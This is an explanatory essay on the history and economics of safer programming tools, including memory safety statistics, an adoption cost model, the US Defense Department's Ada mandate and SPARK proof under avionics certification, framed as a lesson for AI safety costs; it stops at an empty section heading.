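# Why Safer Programming Tools Were Adopted or Rejected, and What That Implies for AI Safety Costs

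## What safer programming tools do and what they cost

Programming languages differ in how many mistakes they let through. In C, the language behind most operating systems, a program can overwrite its own data and keep running. Stricter languages make that error impossible or stop the program when it happens, and separate checking programs can find many errors in C code. A safety-oriented tool is a language, checker or method that rules out or finds classes of error that ordinary tools let through. Engineers have had such tools for about half a century. Organisations adopted some, rejected others, and sometimes dropped one they had adopted, and cost was usually part of the reason. AI developers face a similar decision about what researchers call the safety tax, which is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of making an AI system safe.

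### One bug in four languages

Suppose a program keeps ten temperature readings in an array, a row of numbered slots in memory, and a miscount makes it try to write an eleventh. The array has only ten slots, and the memory after them usually holds something else, perhaps another variable or an address that the processor will jump to later.

C does not check the write, and the language standard leaves the result undefined. In practice the number usually overwrites the neighbouring data, and the program keeps running with that data corrupted. The fault may surface much later or never. An attacker who controls what is written past the end can sometimes overwrite the jump address and run their own code. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that a single faulty line among millions can be enough to compromise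 a whole system.

Ada, a language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s, makes an array's bounds part of its definition. The compiler inserts a check before a write, and an index outside the bounds raises an error, which the program must handle or else it stops. Rust, a newer language for the same low-level work as C, also checks at run time. *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (Van Oorschot, 2023) gives the example of a list with eight elements. A program that tries to read a ninth element by its index stops at once. If it uses a safer function instead, it gets back the value "None", and the programmer has to write code for that case. When the length and the index are both fixed in the program text, the Rust compiler can detect the mistake and reject the program. SPARK, a subset of Ada, comes with a tool that tries to prove, before the program runs, that an index stays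 within its bounds (between 1 and 10, for example) for every possible input. If the proof succeeds, the run-time check is unnecessary.

Memory safety is the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. It rules out spatial errors, like the array bug, and temporal errors, like use-after-free, in which a program uses a piece of memory after giving it back for other uses. Java prevents use-after-free with a garbage collector, which frees memory only once nothing refers to it, and Rust prevents it with ownership rules that the compiler enforces.

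Skilled programmers make these errors too. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes one in the Edge browser. The code correctly checked a position in a string, then ran a step that could change the string's length, and then copied data relying on the old check. Moving the check was an easy fix, but any later cleanup of the code could have undone it.

### Checking without changing language

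Static analysis automatically inspects a program's text for errors without running it. An analyser might track the index variable through the code and detect that a loop runs to eleven. No analyser can detect such errors correctly in every program, so each one misses some errors, raises some false alarms, or both. In *C++ Safety, In Context*, Sutter (2024), then chair of the C++ standards committee, calls rules that raise many false alarms "effectively unadoptable by programmers".

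Model checking automatically explores every state a design can reach, within set limits, to find one that breaks a stated property. An engineer describes the system as states and steps, for instance two servers that may each hold a lock, and states the property, here that the two never hold it at once. If the checker finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead there, often a chain of unlikely events that no tester would think to try. Even ten components with ten states each allow ten billion combinations, so engineers usually check a simplified design, and the code they later write from it can still contain errors.

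Proof has no such limit on the number of states. For the array, a tool turns the line of code into a logical claim (given everything established so far, the index is between 1 and 10) and passes it to an automatic solver. When the solver fails, somebody has to work out whether the code is wrong or the solver needs more information, such as a stated limit on a loop. Proving that a program never misuses memory is much easier than proving that it does what its users want, because the second proof needs a complete written account of what they want. Proof and model checking are both formal methods, which are techniques for stating mathematically what a system must do and checking a design or program against that statement. Watson and colleagues say that formal methods provide very high assurance, but warn of very substantial development costs.

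### Where the 70% figure comes from

The usual argument for memory safety starts from Microsoft's figure that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes and gives a CVE (an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws) each year are memory-safety errors. Matt Miller presented the figure at the BlueHat IL security conference in 2019, and Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) repeated it. Google's browser project separately found the same proportion. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% of 912 high or critical security bugs since 2015 were memory errors, and that half of those were use-after-free bugs. Gaynor's *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* collects further cases, including iOS 12, where memory errors made up 173 of 261 flaws, and six months of Ubuntu's Linux kernel updates, where they made up 65% of the flaws fixed.

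That is unusually good agreement for a field with few solid measurements, and the companies involved had no shared method that could have produced it. But it holds for a particular kind of product. Gaynor limits the claim to codebases of millions of lines in memory-unsafe languages. It is also a share of the flaws that people found and reported, which is a different thing from a share of the harm. Sutter accepts the number and objects to the way the press reads it, since no security expert of Sutter's acquaintance expects 70% fewer break-ins from rewriting the world's C and C++. CVEs are self-reported, and some describe flaws that nobody could exploit. (Sutter also takes the 70% to cover only flaws that a language could have prevented, which is narrower than Microsoft's own wording.)

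Estimates of the share of exploited flaws caused by memory errors vary widely. Hanley (2024), in *Rust Won't Save Us*, examined 41 critical flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as exploited between January 2023 and January 2024. Memory errors caused 20% of them, about eight flaws, while nearly half came from dangerous functions that developers had left open to anyone. Google (2024) estimates that memory errors account for 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. The two figures can both be true. Hanley's sample is small and includes much business software outside the large C and C++ products, while Google's estimate covers only zero-day exploits, the attacks customers can do least about.

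The share can also change. On Android, it fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (cited in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, 2026), then to below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

### Four costs

People who call a safe language "too expensive" may mean any of four things.

Slower programs are the drawback that engineers argue about most, but bounds checks often cause only a small slowdown. When Google (2024) added them to the C++ library that its services use, the average slowdown was 0.30%. Part of the reason is that modern processors predict the outcome of each check in advance and are almost always right. This is why a Rust driver in *The Case for Writing Network Drivers in High-Level Programming Languages* (2019) executed 65% more instructions per packet than the C version but took only 6% more processor cycles.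 Some programs slow down much more. *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance* (Davis, Pai and Palit, 2026) compared 12 C programs with Rust translations. For eight of them, at least one Rust version ran within 10% of C or faster, but one sorting program took 2.95 times as long in Rust because the checks inside its busiest loop had blocked other compiler optimisations. The gap disappeared once the researchers had the compiler move the redundant checks out of the loop.

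Engineering effort means the hours spent learning a tool, sorting its warnings and writing the extra statements it needs. Microsoft estimated that its more complex static analysis tools took a month or two to learn. Full proof requires the most effort.

Later delivery needs its own entry because spending more does not always prevent it. A company can hire more engineers and still ship after its rival. Watson and colleagues consider diverting engineers from other work a more important obstacle than the direct expense, and they see a real risk that a vendor that moves first will be at a disadvantage in the market. Safer tools can also save time. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes to Android spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes do.

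The switching cost is the one-time cost of moving existing code, staff and suppliers to a new tool. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of about $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. That is a round number, but even a tenth of it would rule out wholesale rewriting for most owners of old code. Sutter notes that some code cannot be moved at any price, because nobody understands it any more or it belongs to a third party that refuses changes.

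The balance between the work of switching and the ongoing work depends on the tool. A static analyser takes almost no work to adopt but needs steady effort afterwards. Switching to a new language may take far more work than everything that follows.

### The adoption condition

A rule of thumb puts these costs against the gains. An organisation adopts a tool when

B + s·p·L > C

C is the total of the four costs. L is the damage a serious failure would do to everyone, and s is the share of that damage the adopter bears. p is how much the tool lowers the chance of that failure, so a fall from 15% to 5% gives p = 10%. B is every other gain the adopter keeps, such as faster development, fewer repairs or a contract it would otherwise lose.

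When attackers get into a hospital through a flaw in a vendor's software, the vendor pays for a patch and suffers some embarrassment, but the hospital bears the rest of the losses. Watson and colleagues describe this as a potential market failure because the vendor gets the savings from skipping memory safety immediately, while the losses come later and fall on many others.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 10%, L is $50 million, s is 20% and B is zero. The tool then prevents an expected $5 million of damage, of which the company would have borne $1 million. If the tool costs $3 million, the company refuses it, even though adopting it would save $2 million overall. There are four ways to change the company's decision.

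| Change | For example | What it takes here |
|---|---|---|
| Raise s | Legal liability for failures | Company bears more than 60% of the damage |
| Raise B | Faster development, or customers who pay for safety | Other gains above $2 million |
| Cut costs | Automation of the checking or the rewriting | Total cost below $1 million |
| Compel | A mandate, meaning a binding requirement | Refusal costs the company more than $2 million |

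Even full liability gives a company a financial reason to adopt the tool only if the tool prevents more damage than it costs. If p were 5%, the tool would prevent only $2.5 million of damage, and a company liable for all of it would still be right to refuse to pay $3 million for the tool. A mandate works only as long as companies are penalized for refusing. A company that receives a waiver, which is official permission not to follow the mandate in a particular case, faces the same calculation it did before the mandate.

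In real decisions nobody knows p or L, so managers compare guesses. In *Socio-PLT*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2012) discuss an earlier version of the condition, used by the language designer Erik Meijer, in which the chance of change depends on the perceived crisis divided by the perceived pain of adoption. They find it insightful but too simple, partly because people often know that something is good for them and still don't adopt it. This is a particular problem for safety, because its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. Programmers also tend to try a new tool on a small program, where the errors it prevents in large programs rarely occur.

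### What developers weigh, and what counts as winning

Safety is a modest factor in the best evidence on how programmers choose languages. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) combined records of more than 200,000 open-source projects with several surveys. In the most relevant survey, 1,679 respondents, nine in ten of them professional programmers, rated how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced their choice of language for their latest project. Asking about a real project was sensible because people answer differently when asked about their ideals than when asked about their decisions.

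Open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that anyone may use, ranked first, with over 60% of respondents saying they had a medium or strong influence on their choice of language. Factors related to existing code or familiarity with the language took four of the top five places, while safety and correctness ranked tenth. A language's overall popularity and the developer's previous language were enough to predict more than 75% of the choices in the project records.

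In terms of the condition, these developers mostly weighed B and the switching cost. Respondents at larger companies gave more weight to correctness, but also to existing code, which discourages switching. The respondents were volunteers, largely American readers of technology sites, surveyed in 2012, three years before Rust's first stable release. A survey of programmers leaves out the buyers and regulators who sometimes make the choice for them.

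A tool's share of new code is a better measure of its success than its share of all existing code, because so much existing code is old. A language could take every new project for five years and still look marginal beside decades of C. For a checker, the equivalent measure is the share of new changes that it checks. On Android, Vander Stoep's counts of net lines added show Rust level with C++ in 2024 and slightly ahead in the first three quarters of 2025, within the code that Google itself writes. The other test is whether engineers keep using the tool once they are free to go back, after an order lapses, a subsidy stops or the memory of a crisis fades. Use under orders is weaker evidence, because an organisation will then use the tool whether or not it thinks the tool is worthwhile.

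## Ordering the use of a language: the Pentagon and Ada

In 1983 the US Department of Defense ordered its programmers and contractors to use Ada. The department had commissioned the language and paid for the software they wrote, and from 1990 an act of Congress backed the order. Even so, by 1994 over a fifth of the department's mission-critical code in conventional languages was in C, which it had never approved. It withdrew the order in 1997.

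### From 450 languages to one

In the early 1970s nobody knew how many programming languages the Defense Department's systems used. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the National Research Council report that is the main study of the policy, gives the usual estimate of at least 450 languages and dialects. Some served a single project or contractor. The department had to pay for compilers and training for all of them, and often only the company that had built a system could maintain it. Between 1968 and 1973 the total cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51% while hardware prices fell sharply. Some people argued that the extra money bought extra functions, but most at the time saw the increase as a sign of problems with software.

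The case for a common language was partly about errors, but much of it was about money and dependence on suppliers. A 1976 directive required projects to choose from a short list of approved languages. None of the existing languages suited embedded systems, the computers inside weapons and other equipment, which accounted for more than half of the department's software costs. The department therefore commissioned a new language, and its staff, contractors and outside experts helped write the requirements. The result, Ada, came out in 1980 and became a standard in 1983.

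Besides checking bounds, Ada lets a programmer declare that a distance and a temperature are different types, and the compiler then rejects a program that mixes them up. It also checks that the separately written parts of a large program fit together, which matters when several contractors write them.

### The orders

In 1983 Richard DeLauer, an undersecretary of defense, made Ada compulsory for new mission-critical applications. Ada compilers were still immature, many contracts used other languages, and Ada systems remained in the minority. Directive 3405.1 of 1987 widened the rule to most of the department's software. It made Ada the single common language for weapons, intelligence and command systems, and the default for everything else unless another approved language would cost less over the application's life. Old systems could keep their languages until somebody redesigned or added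 more than a third of the code.

Congress turned the policy into law in 1990. The provision in Public Law 101-511, which Feldman posted to an internet newsgroup that December, required Ada for all the department's software from June 1991 where cost-effective, unless a designated official granted an exemption. Congress repeated the requirement in the 1993 appropriations act, and according to a legal opinion that Garlington posted, this version would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

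The law was not a response to evidence that Ada saved money. In *Programming Language* (1989), GAO, Congress's auditor, had reported that 87% of the 100 Ada projects it examined were still planned or in development. The department had incomplete records and had not designed projects to measure whether Ada saved money in the long run. The law also did not produce a uniform rule. In 1991 GAO found that all the services required Ada for weapons but only the Army and Air Force required it for information systems, and that the services interpreted the section on waivers differently.

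### How a waiver worked

The National Research Council gives the example of a project with three parts: new flight software, a simulator that builds on an existing one in C, and ground test equipment that mixes new and old code in several languages. The manager wants to keep the simulator in C.

1. The manager checks whether the rule applies. Off-the-shelf products and software that a contractor maintains are exempt.
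2. If it does apply, the manager has to show that another language would cost less over the system's whole life, and has to pick that language from the approved list. The list includes Fortran, Cobol and several older military languages, but not C.
3. The request goes to the office of an assistant secretary of defense or of the service's top acquisition official, far above the project.
4. That office decides it separately from the reviews that settle the project's other key decisions.
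5. The policy treats the system as a whole, so the manager is pushed either to write all three parts in Ada or to seek a waiver for all three.

Read strictly, the second step ruled out C, which was not on the list. Officials seem to have been more flexible, since the purpose of a 1991 U.S. Air Force study was to identify when a waiver for C++, which was also not on the list, might be justified.

The rules also required projects to use validated Ada compilers, meaning ones that had passed an official set of tests. In Harbaugh's newsgroup thread *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* (1997), an engineer named Robert Eachus described what happened to a project when validation lapsed for the only Ada compiler for its machine. The project could not use the compiler, and it could hardly get a waiver either, because an Ada compiler existed.

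### What 31 waivers imply

The services told the National Research Council that they had granted 31 waivers since 1992, with 14 from the Navy, 14 from the Air Force and 3 from the Army. A number this small could mean that officials rejected nearly all requests, that nearly all projects used Ada, or that projects used other languages without asking.

Officials granted most requests, so even if they had refused almost half, they would have received about 60 in roughly four years.

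Ada was far from universal in the department's mission-critical software. In 1994, 79% of that software was in third-generation languages, the conventional family that includes Ada, C and Fortran. Ada made up 33% of this third-generation code, other approved languages 37%, C 22% and C++ 3%. Much of the code in other approved languages may be older than the mandate, so it is weak evidence of noncompliance. The C code is stronger evidence because C was never on the approved list. The department had nearly 50 million lines of mission-critical Ada, so C's 22% share was roughly 33 million lines. To cover all of it, the 31 waivers would have had to average more than a million lines each.

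Some of that C needed no waiver, because it was older than the rule or contractors maintained it, and the count leaves out waivers from before 1992. But the projects could have been complying only if these exceptions explained nearly all of the 33 million lines. The Council did not think they could, and concluded that many projects had "ignored or manipulated" the waiver policy.

The department drew the opposite conclusion from the small number of waiver requests, taking it as a sign that everyone was complying, according to a congressional aide who claimed to have drafted the 1990 provision. Hagerty (1992), in *ADA AND THE MANDATE*, recounts telling the aide that commands might not be asking for waivers, and the aide agreed that this was possible. The law contained no penalties, and the aide said that Congress could not add any without documented cases of disobedience, but a project that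 skipped the waiver produced no document. This is one person's report of a conversation, though it fits what the Council found four years later. It also fits Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996), which reported that neither Emmett Paige Jr., the assistant secretary in charge of computing, nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who lacked waivers.

### Why managers did not ask

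Managers avoided requesting waivers even though requests were usually approved. Many feared that a request would reflect badly on them, and staff told the National Research Council that waivers were hard to defend. Asking also meant extra work and drew the attention of a very senior office, while not asking had no apparent downside, so even a manager who was almost sure of approval could reasonably decide not to ask.

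The same fear led other managers to use Ada where it was a poor choice. Some projects rejected good tools for building screens and menus solely because they were not written in Ada or did not generate Ada code. The order therefore burdened cautious managers without changing what bolder ones did.

The officials who granted waivers could cope only because few people requested them. To judge whether C would be cheaper for a radar display over twenty years, an official would need to understand the design, know which tools were on sale and have some idea of who would maintain the code. The Council concluded that the offices lacked the expertise to do this for the number of requests that full compliance would have produced. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body, had warned in 1987 that the department lacked adequate career paths for software specialists, and cutbacks in the early 1990s appear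 to have sent many of them to industry.

Sometimes the pressure to disobey came from senior officers. Robert Dewar, whose company sold support for an Ada compiler, wrote in Harbaugh's thread about a project director who wanted a tool for translating Ada into C++. The director's team preferred Ada, but the general in charge insisted on C++.

### Why civilians stayed away

The department had hoped that civilian firms would also adopt Ada, which would have spread the cost of compilers and training, but few did. The National Research Council cites one estimate that Ada accounted for only 2% of all computer applications in the United States, and another that fewer than 5% of professional programmers used it.

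Ada was hard to compile, and production-quality compilers did not appear until several years after 1980. They were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. A new processor usually got a C compiler first, then a C++ one, and often an Ada one last, because C compilers were easier to build and sold in larger numbers.

Ada programmers also had trouble using other people's software. A program that needs a database or a window on the screen calls a ready-made component through its interface, the set of functions the component offers. Vendors wrote these interfaces for C. An Ada version often came months or years later and cost more, and a team that wrote its own had to update it to match every change the vendor made. Programmers in Meyerovich and Rabkin's later survey ranked open-source libraries first among the factors in choosing a language, so this handicap was probably heavier than it sounds.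 Early Ada systems were also designed on the assumption that Ada controlled the whole machine, which is reasonable in a missile but awkward on a computer with its own operating system.

Few students learned Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges and universities with computer science courses found 285 that taught any Ada. Only 6 of the top 53 American departments did, and only 1 of the top 10. Universities tend to teach what employers ask for, and few employers asked for Ada. In two big newspapers, fewer than 3% of the references to languages and tools in job advertisements were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++. As defence budgets shrank, even an engineer who thought Ada was the best tool for a project had a personal reason to want C++ experience.

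Ada's military background also put people off. The publicity was heavily military, export controls restricted the technology for a time, and the tools the department funded went to its own organisations and contractors. No other sponsor appeared. In a survey of four civilian industries, two-thirds of the people who chose languages had heard of Ada, but only a fifth knew much about it.

Many organisations evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s, when its tools were at their worst, and invested in something else. When the tools improved, they saw no reason to look again. The department supported the development of one of the better tools, GNAT, a free compiler for the revised language Ada 95. Anyone could download it, and it was fairly easy to adapt to new processors because it shared much of its code with the widely used GNU C compiler. But by the time GNAT was available, C++ was well established and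 Java was attracting enthusiasts.

The number of institutions using Ada in their first programming courses rose from 57 in 1993 to 147 in 1996, while the department was giving out teaching grants and making cheaper compilers available. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from the grants and how much from the compilers, and 147 is still a small number. But the grants and the compilers both lowered the cost of choosing Ada, which the order to use it had never done.

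### Whether Ada was worth ordering

The most careful comparison comes from Verdix, a company that made Ada compilers and debugging tools. Zeigler (1995), in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*, analysed the firm's records of changes to its products, which it had not kept for the purpose of comparing languages. Verdix started in C in 1983, because no good Ada compiler existed, and increasingly wrote new code in Ada from 1986. By 1991 it had about as much code in Ada as in C. Of the 62 people who contributed, 60 had worked in both languages, with the same tools and test methods.

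Zeigler found that C cost $10.52 a line and Ada $6.62. Lines in different languages are not equivalent, so Zeigler also compared the cost of adding a feature, which was 1.63 times as high in C. The National Research Council, which made its own allowance for Ada's wordiness, put the ratio at 1.37. The gap in errors was much larger, with customers finding 1,020 bugs in the C code and 122 in the Ada code. New staff seemed to become productive in Ada at least as quickly as in C, although three-quarters of them arrived with substantial C experience and fewer than a quarter with substantial Ada experience.

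The C code was older, however, and included the biggest and most central parts of the product. In the most expensive parts of the code, C needed 1.58 times as many fixes per feature as Ada, compared with about twice as many overall, so some of Ada's overall advantage came from the kind of work it was used for. Verdix wrote one component, the optimiser, first in C and then in Ada. Customers reported 31 bugs in the C version over four years and 10 in the Ada version over the same length of time, but different people wrote the Ada version, to a new design. Verdix also sold Ada tools, so it had an interest in the result and unusually expert Ada programmers. The result is good evidence that Ada reduced errors at Verdix, but an ordinary contractor might have gained much less.

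*Subtract C, Add Ada* (McCormick, 1995) reports a starker contrast among students. Teams of three or four at a state university in New York wrote about 15,000 lines of code to run several trains on a large model railway without collisions. In the first five years they used C and no team finished, even after McCormick began supplying more than half of the code. In the first semester with Ada, about half of the teams finished without that help. Later, with some supporting code, about 75% did, and by 2009 McCormick put the figure at over 80%.

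This was not a controlled experiment. Different students took the course each year, and the teacher gained experience over time. The students had learned Pascal or Modula-2, which look much more like Ada than like C. Neuner (2007), in *Re: why teach about compilers*, argued that the students were unprepared for the course and that Ada was "a crutch rather than a savior". That may be right, but the objection is weaker for a buyer such as the Pentagon, which had to rely on many programmers of average skill. Better teaching alone cannot easily explain the jump from no teams to half of them, which came just as the teacher withdrew the help.

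The Council gathered several other comparisons. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had tracked errors in satellite flight software. Reifer, a consultant, had a private database of 190 recent projects. The definitions of a defect differ, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

| Source and setting | Defects per 1,000 lines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zeigler: compilers and tools | C 0.68, Ada 0.10 | C $10.52 a line, Ada $6.62 |
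| NASA: satellite flight software | Fortran 4.8, Ada 2.1 | Ada 40% below Fortran for the same functions |
| Reifer: airborne and space weapons | C 0.8, C++ 0.6, Ada 0.3 | C $175 a line, Ada $150 |
| Reifer: military information systems | C 6.0, C++ 4.0, Ada 3.0 | C and C++ $25 a line, Ada $30 |

Boeing's experience was less favorable to Ada, which accounted for 70% of the lines of code developed for the 777 airliner. The company found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

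The National Research Council concluded that Ada code probably had fewer defects, but that the evidence was too weak to say it was cheaper. That seems fair, and perhaps a little generous to Ada, because nobody had rigorously peer reviewed the studies, successful projects may have been more likely to report their numbers, and the committee included people from two firms that sold Ada products. Zeigler and NASA both found that factors such as design, testing and code reuse mattered more than the language.

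### Who kept the savings

Verdix maintained its own code, so it kept whatever Ada saved, but a defence contractor usually did not keep those savings. The Pentagon chose suppliers one system at a time and looked mainly at development cost, and the National Research Council warned that bidders could therefore win with cheap but fragile software. The contractor paid for compilers and training, while most of the gain from fewer repairs went to the Pentagon years later.

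In Harbaugh's thread, Dave Wood, a product manager at an Ada vendor, proposed treating any software bid that used Ada as if it were 20% better than its rivals. He argued that if the government believed Ada saved money over a system's life, it should be willing to pay for that at the start. Larry Kilgallen suggested making contractors bear the later costs and damages instead. Ken Garlington, who worked for a maker of fighter aircraft, answered that nobody had worked out how to do that. The department certified each system as correct before accepting it, and it could not hold a contractor liable for the upkeep of software the contractor was not allowed to maintain.

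Dewar preferred a purchasing rule. The government had once bought only computers that came with a validated compiler for COBOL, an older business language. Programmers could still choose another language, but they never had to reject COBOL because the machine lacked a compiler. A similar rule for Ada would have directly addressed the late compilers and missing interfaces, and would have been much easier to check than millions of lines of contractors' code.

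### Resentment or lax enforcement

Paige came to believe that the mandate was hurting Ada. Many engineers resented it on principle, and Keller, a trade journalist, reported in 1997 their standing complaint that officials were "shoving Ada down our throats". Dewar added that an order confined to weapons would lead everyone else to think Ada was unsuitable for other work. Ralph Crafts, a vice president at another Ada vendor, told Keller that the mandate had never been enforced, so removing it would change nothing.

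These views can be reconciled, since a rule can annoy everyone it addresses even if few of them have to follow it. But neither is quite right about the result. Ada's share of defence code was many times its share of civilian code, so the mandate and the money behind it probably had some effect, though Ada was also best suited to defence work. And resentment cannot explain slow compilers or missing interfaces, which would have held Ada back even among people who had never heard of the mandate.

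### A narrower order, or none

The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and dropping it for everything else. In areas like logistics and office systems, where commercial products dominated, Ada generally cost more. Even in warfighting systems, the requirement would apply only to parts that were critical or had more than 10,000 lines, and only if no better ready-made product existed and no other language would be cheaper over the system's life. A review of the whole engineering plan, involving other software experts, would replace the separate waiver.

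The Council also asked for $15 million a year to support the requirement. Of this, $8 million would go to tools for critical software and $1.5 million to university courses, with smaller sums for interfaces, compiler tests and a central support office. The department's Ada budget had been $10 million in 1994 and was falling toward zero. The Council advised the department to fund Ada properly or drop the requirement. It preferred funding Ada, because the department already had 50 million lines of Ada to maintain and many of its program offices knew too little about software to reject a bad bid.

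In a February 1997 email that Harbaugh posted but could not vouch for, Paige supported the $15 million and accepted every recommendation except the narrower mandate. A department spokeswoman confirmed to Keller that Paige wanted to end the mandate and keep Ada as the preferred language. *Ada - 20 Years After the Mandate* (Hamilton and Pape, 2017) dates the end of the mandate to April 29, 1997.

According to Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, the fiscal 1998 budget contained no money for the office, which had promoted Ada since 1980 and cost about $4 million a year. The Defense Department closed it that September, although a Senate committee had questioned the decision. The department also dropped the idea of a preferred language, and a senior official told Congress that all languages were now "on equal footing". The department turned increasingly to C and C++.

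That shift does not show whether the mandate had been holding Ada back, because the mandate and the subsidy ended at almost the same time. Ada survived, and Electronic Design's *11 Myths About Ada* (2016) describes it as established in high-reliability real-time systems, especially those with safety or security requirements, where customers and certifiers had their own reasons to want it.

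## Demand from certifiers and high-stakes customers: SPARK

The Pentagon stopped requiring Ada in 1997, but makers of aircraft, railway systems and air traffic control software kept choosing it. Some chose SPARK, the subset of Ada designed for proof. These firms usually cannot put a product into service until an outside body has accepted evidence that its software is safe, and that evidence is expensive to produce whatever language the software is written in.

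### What SPARK leaves out, and what a contract adds

SPARK grew out of work at the University of Southampton in the 1980s, and the British firm Praxis later developed it. Its designers removed the parts of Ada that make a program's behaviour hard to predict from its text. A SPARK function cannot change anything outside itself, so the order in which a compiler evaluates an expression doesn't matter. Two names cannot refer to the same memory if changing one could silently alter the other. Pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, break that rule so easily that SPARK banned them until 2019, but it now allows them under ownership rules like Rust's. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (2024), by members of the SPARK development team, describes today's SPARK as a large subset of Ada that excludes only features that would prevent proof.

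Programmers state what a procedure should do in a contract. The precondition is what must be true when another part of the program calls the procedure, and the postcondition is what will be true when it finishes. Take the array of ten temperature readings again, with a counter, Count, that can hold any number from 0 to 10:

```ada
procedure Add (Value : Reading) with
  Pre  => Count < 10,
  Post => Count = Count'Old + 1 and then Log (Count) = Value;
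```

Count'Old means the counter's value before the call. The procedure itself has two lines, which raise Count by one and store the value in that slot. The proof has three parts:

1. On entry Count is between 0 and 9, because its type rules out anything lower and the precondition anything higher. After the first line it is between 1 and 10, so the write stays inside the array.
2. At the end Count has risen by one and that slot holds the value, so the postcondition is true.
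3. Wherever the program calls Add, Count must be below 10. If a loop could make an eleventh call, the tool cannot prove this and reports the call. The programmer then has to decide what happens when the log is full.

In ordinary Ada, a contract can run as a check, and the program stops if the check fails. *The Work of Proof in SPARK* (Dross, 2022) explains that SPARK aims to prove, before the program runs, that no such check can fail. The tool proves each procedure separately and relies only on the contracts of the others, so the proof of a large program is divided into many small ones.

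The proof covers only what the contract states. This contract does not require Add to leave the other nine readings unchanged, so a version of Add that erased them would still pass.

### Buying part of a proof

Few teams need to prove everything, and SPARK's developers describe four main levels of assurance.

| Level | What the tool establishes | Where teams use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Every variable has a value before use, and no two names clash over the same memory | As much of the code as possible |
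| Silver | No run-time errors, such as a bad array index, an overflow or a division by zero | The default for high-integrity software |
| Gold | Chosen properties hold, for example that an alarm sounds when a reading leaves the safe range | Code with specific safety or security duties |
| Platinum | Every procedure meets a complete specification | The most critical applications |

The developers say that Silver usually takes a relatively small extra investment, but higher levels can take much more. For one library of search trees, the contracts were twice as long as the code, and the extra statements that guided the solvers were five times as long. Such proofs are also fragile, because often only one solver can prove a given step, and a small change to the code may make that solver fail.

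The levels are recent names for an old practice. When the Eurofighter programme chose SPARK for its most critical systems in the early 1990s, provers were weak and computers were slow, so the programme began with only the restricted language and the analysis of how data flows through a program. A project can also mix levels. SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters operate safely from naval ships, had full functional proof for its most critical part and proof of the absence of run-time errors for the rest.

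### How certification changes the sums

DO-178C, the standard that regulators apply to airliner software, sets objectives that developers must show evidence of meeting, with more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. It requires extensive verification, which accounts for more than half the cost of avionics software, but it does not require proof or any particular language, such as Ada or SPARK. For the most critical code, developers must test against every requirement and show that each condition in each decision can independently change the outcome. *Integrating Formal Program Verification with Testing* (Comar, Kanig and Moy) points out that verification keeps getting more expensive because larger programs need more tests, and all of those tests need maintenance.

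DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some of those tests, usually those of individual procedures, with proof. Applicants could propose formal methods before, but they had no agreed way to get certification credit for them. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the supplement as an effort to make proof a recognised approach.

Proof can replace tests only if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Measuring how much code the tests exercise is no longer useful once proof has replaced them, so the developer also has to show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended data flows or surplus code. Military Embedded Systems reports that a combination of proof and manual review can show this.

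Integration tests are still needed because SPARK proves properties of the source code, while the aircraft runs compiled code. The team can run these tests twice, first with the contracts switched on as run-time checks and then with them off. If the outputs match, the team can be confident that compiling the contracts did not affect the rest of the program. If a contract fails in the first run, the cause is probably a compiler error.

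In the adoption condition, the money a company saves by writing fewer tests counts towards B, the gains it keeps. The company in the earlier example refused a $3 million tool because it would prevent only $1 million in damage to the company. Suppose a regulator also requires tests, and proof replaces $2.5 million worth of them. The tool is now worth $3.5 million to the company, so the company adopts it, even though it cares no more about accidents than before.

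Replacing tests with proof was cost-effective at Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, according to *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, who include staff of both companies. The gain came from maintenance, where engineers repeat the same verification after each change. This suggests that the case for proof is weaker for software that a company certifies once and does not change. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus had been introducing formal verification into its avionics work since 2001, much of it for programs in C. Certification therefore creates demand for proof, which benefits SPARK's rivals as well as SPARK.

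Suppliers helped write the rules. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Praxis and AdaCore, which now develops and sells the SPARK tools, as committee members. It also lists American and European regulators, several aircraft makers and LDRA, which sells testing tools, so the committee did not represent only SPARK's suppliers.

Other standards put more pressure on developers. The European rail standard EN 50128 "highly recommends" formal methods for the most critical software, and suppliers must justify not using them. In the 1990s a British defence standard required formal methods for safety-critical systems. SHOLIS was built under that standard, and King (1999) answers the complaint that it was unrealistic by describing the work, which included 500 pages of proofs about the specification and design and about 9,000 proved claims about the code. The proofs about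 the specification found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing. So part of SPARK's early market did depend on a mandate, though the mandate required a kind of evidence and left the choice of language open.

### What the projects cost

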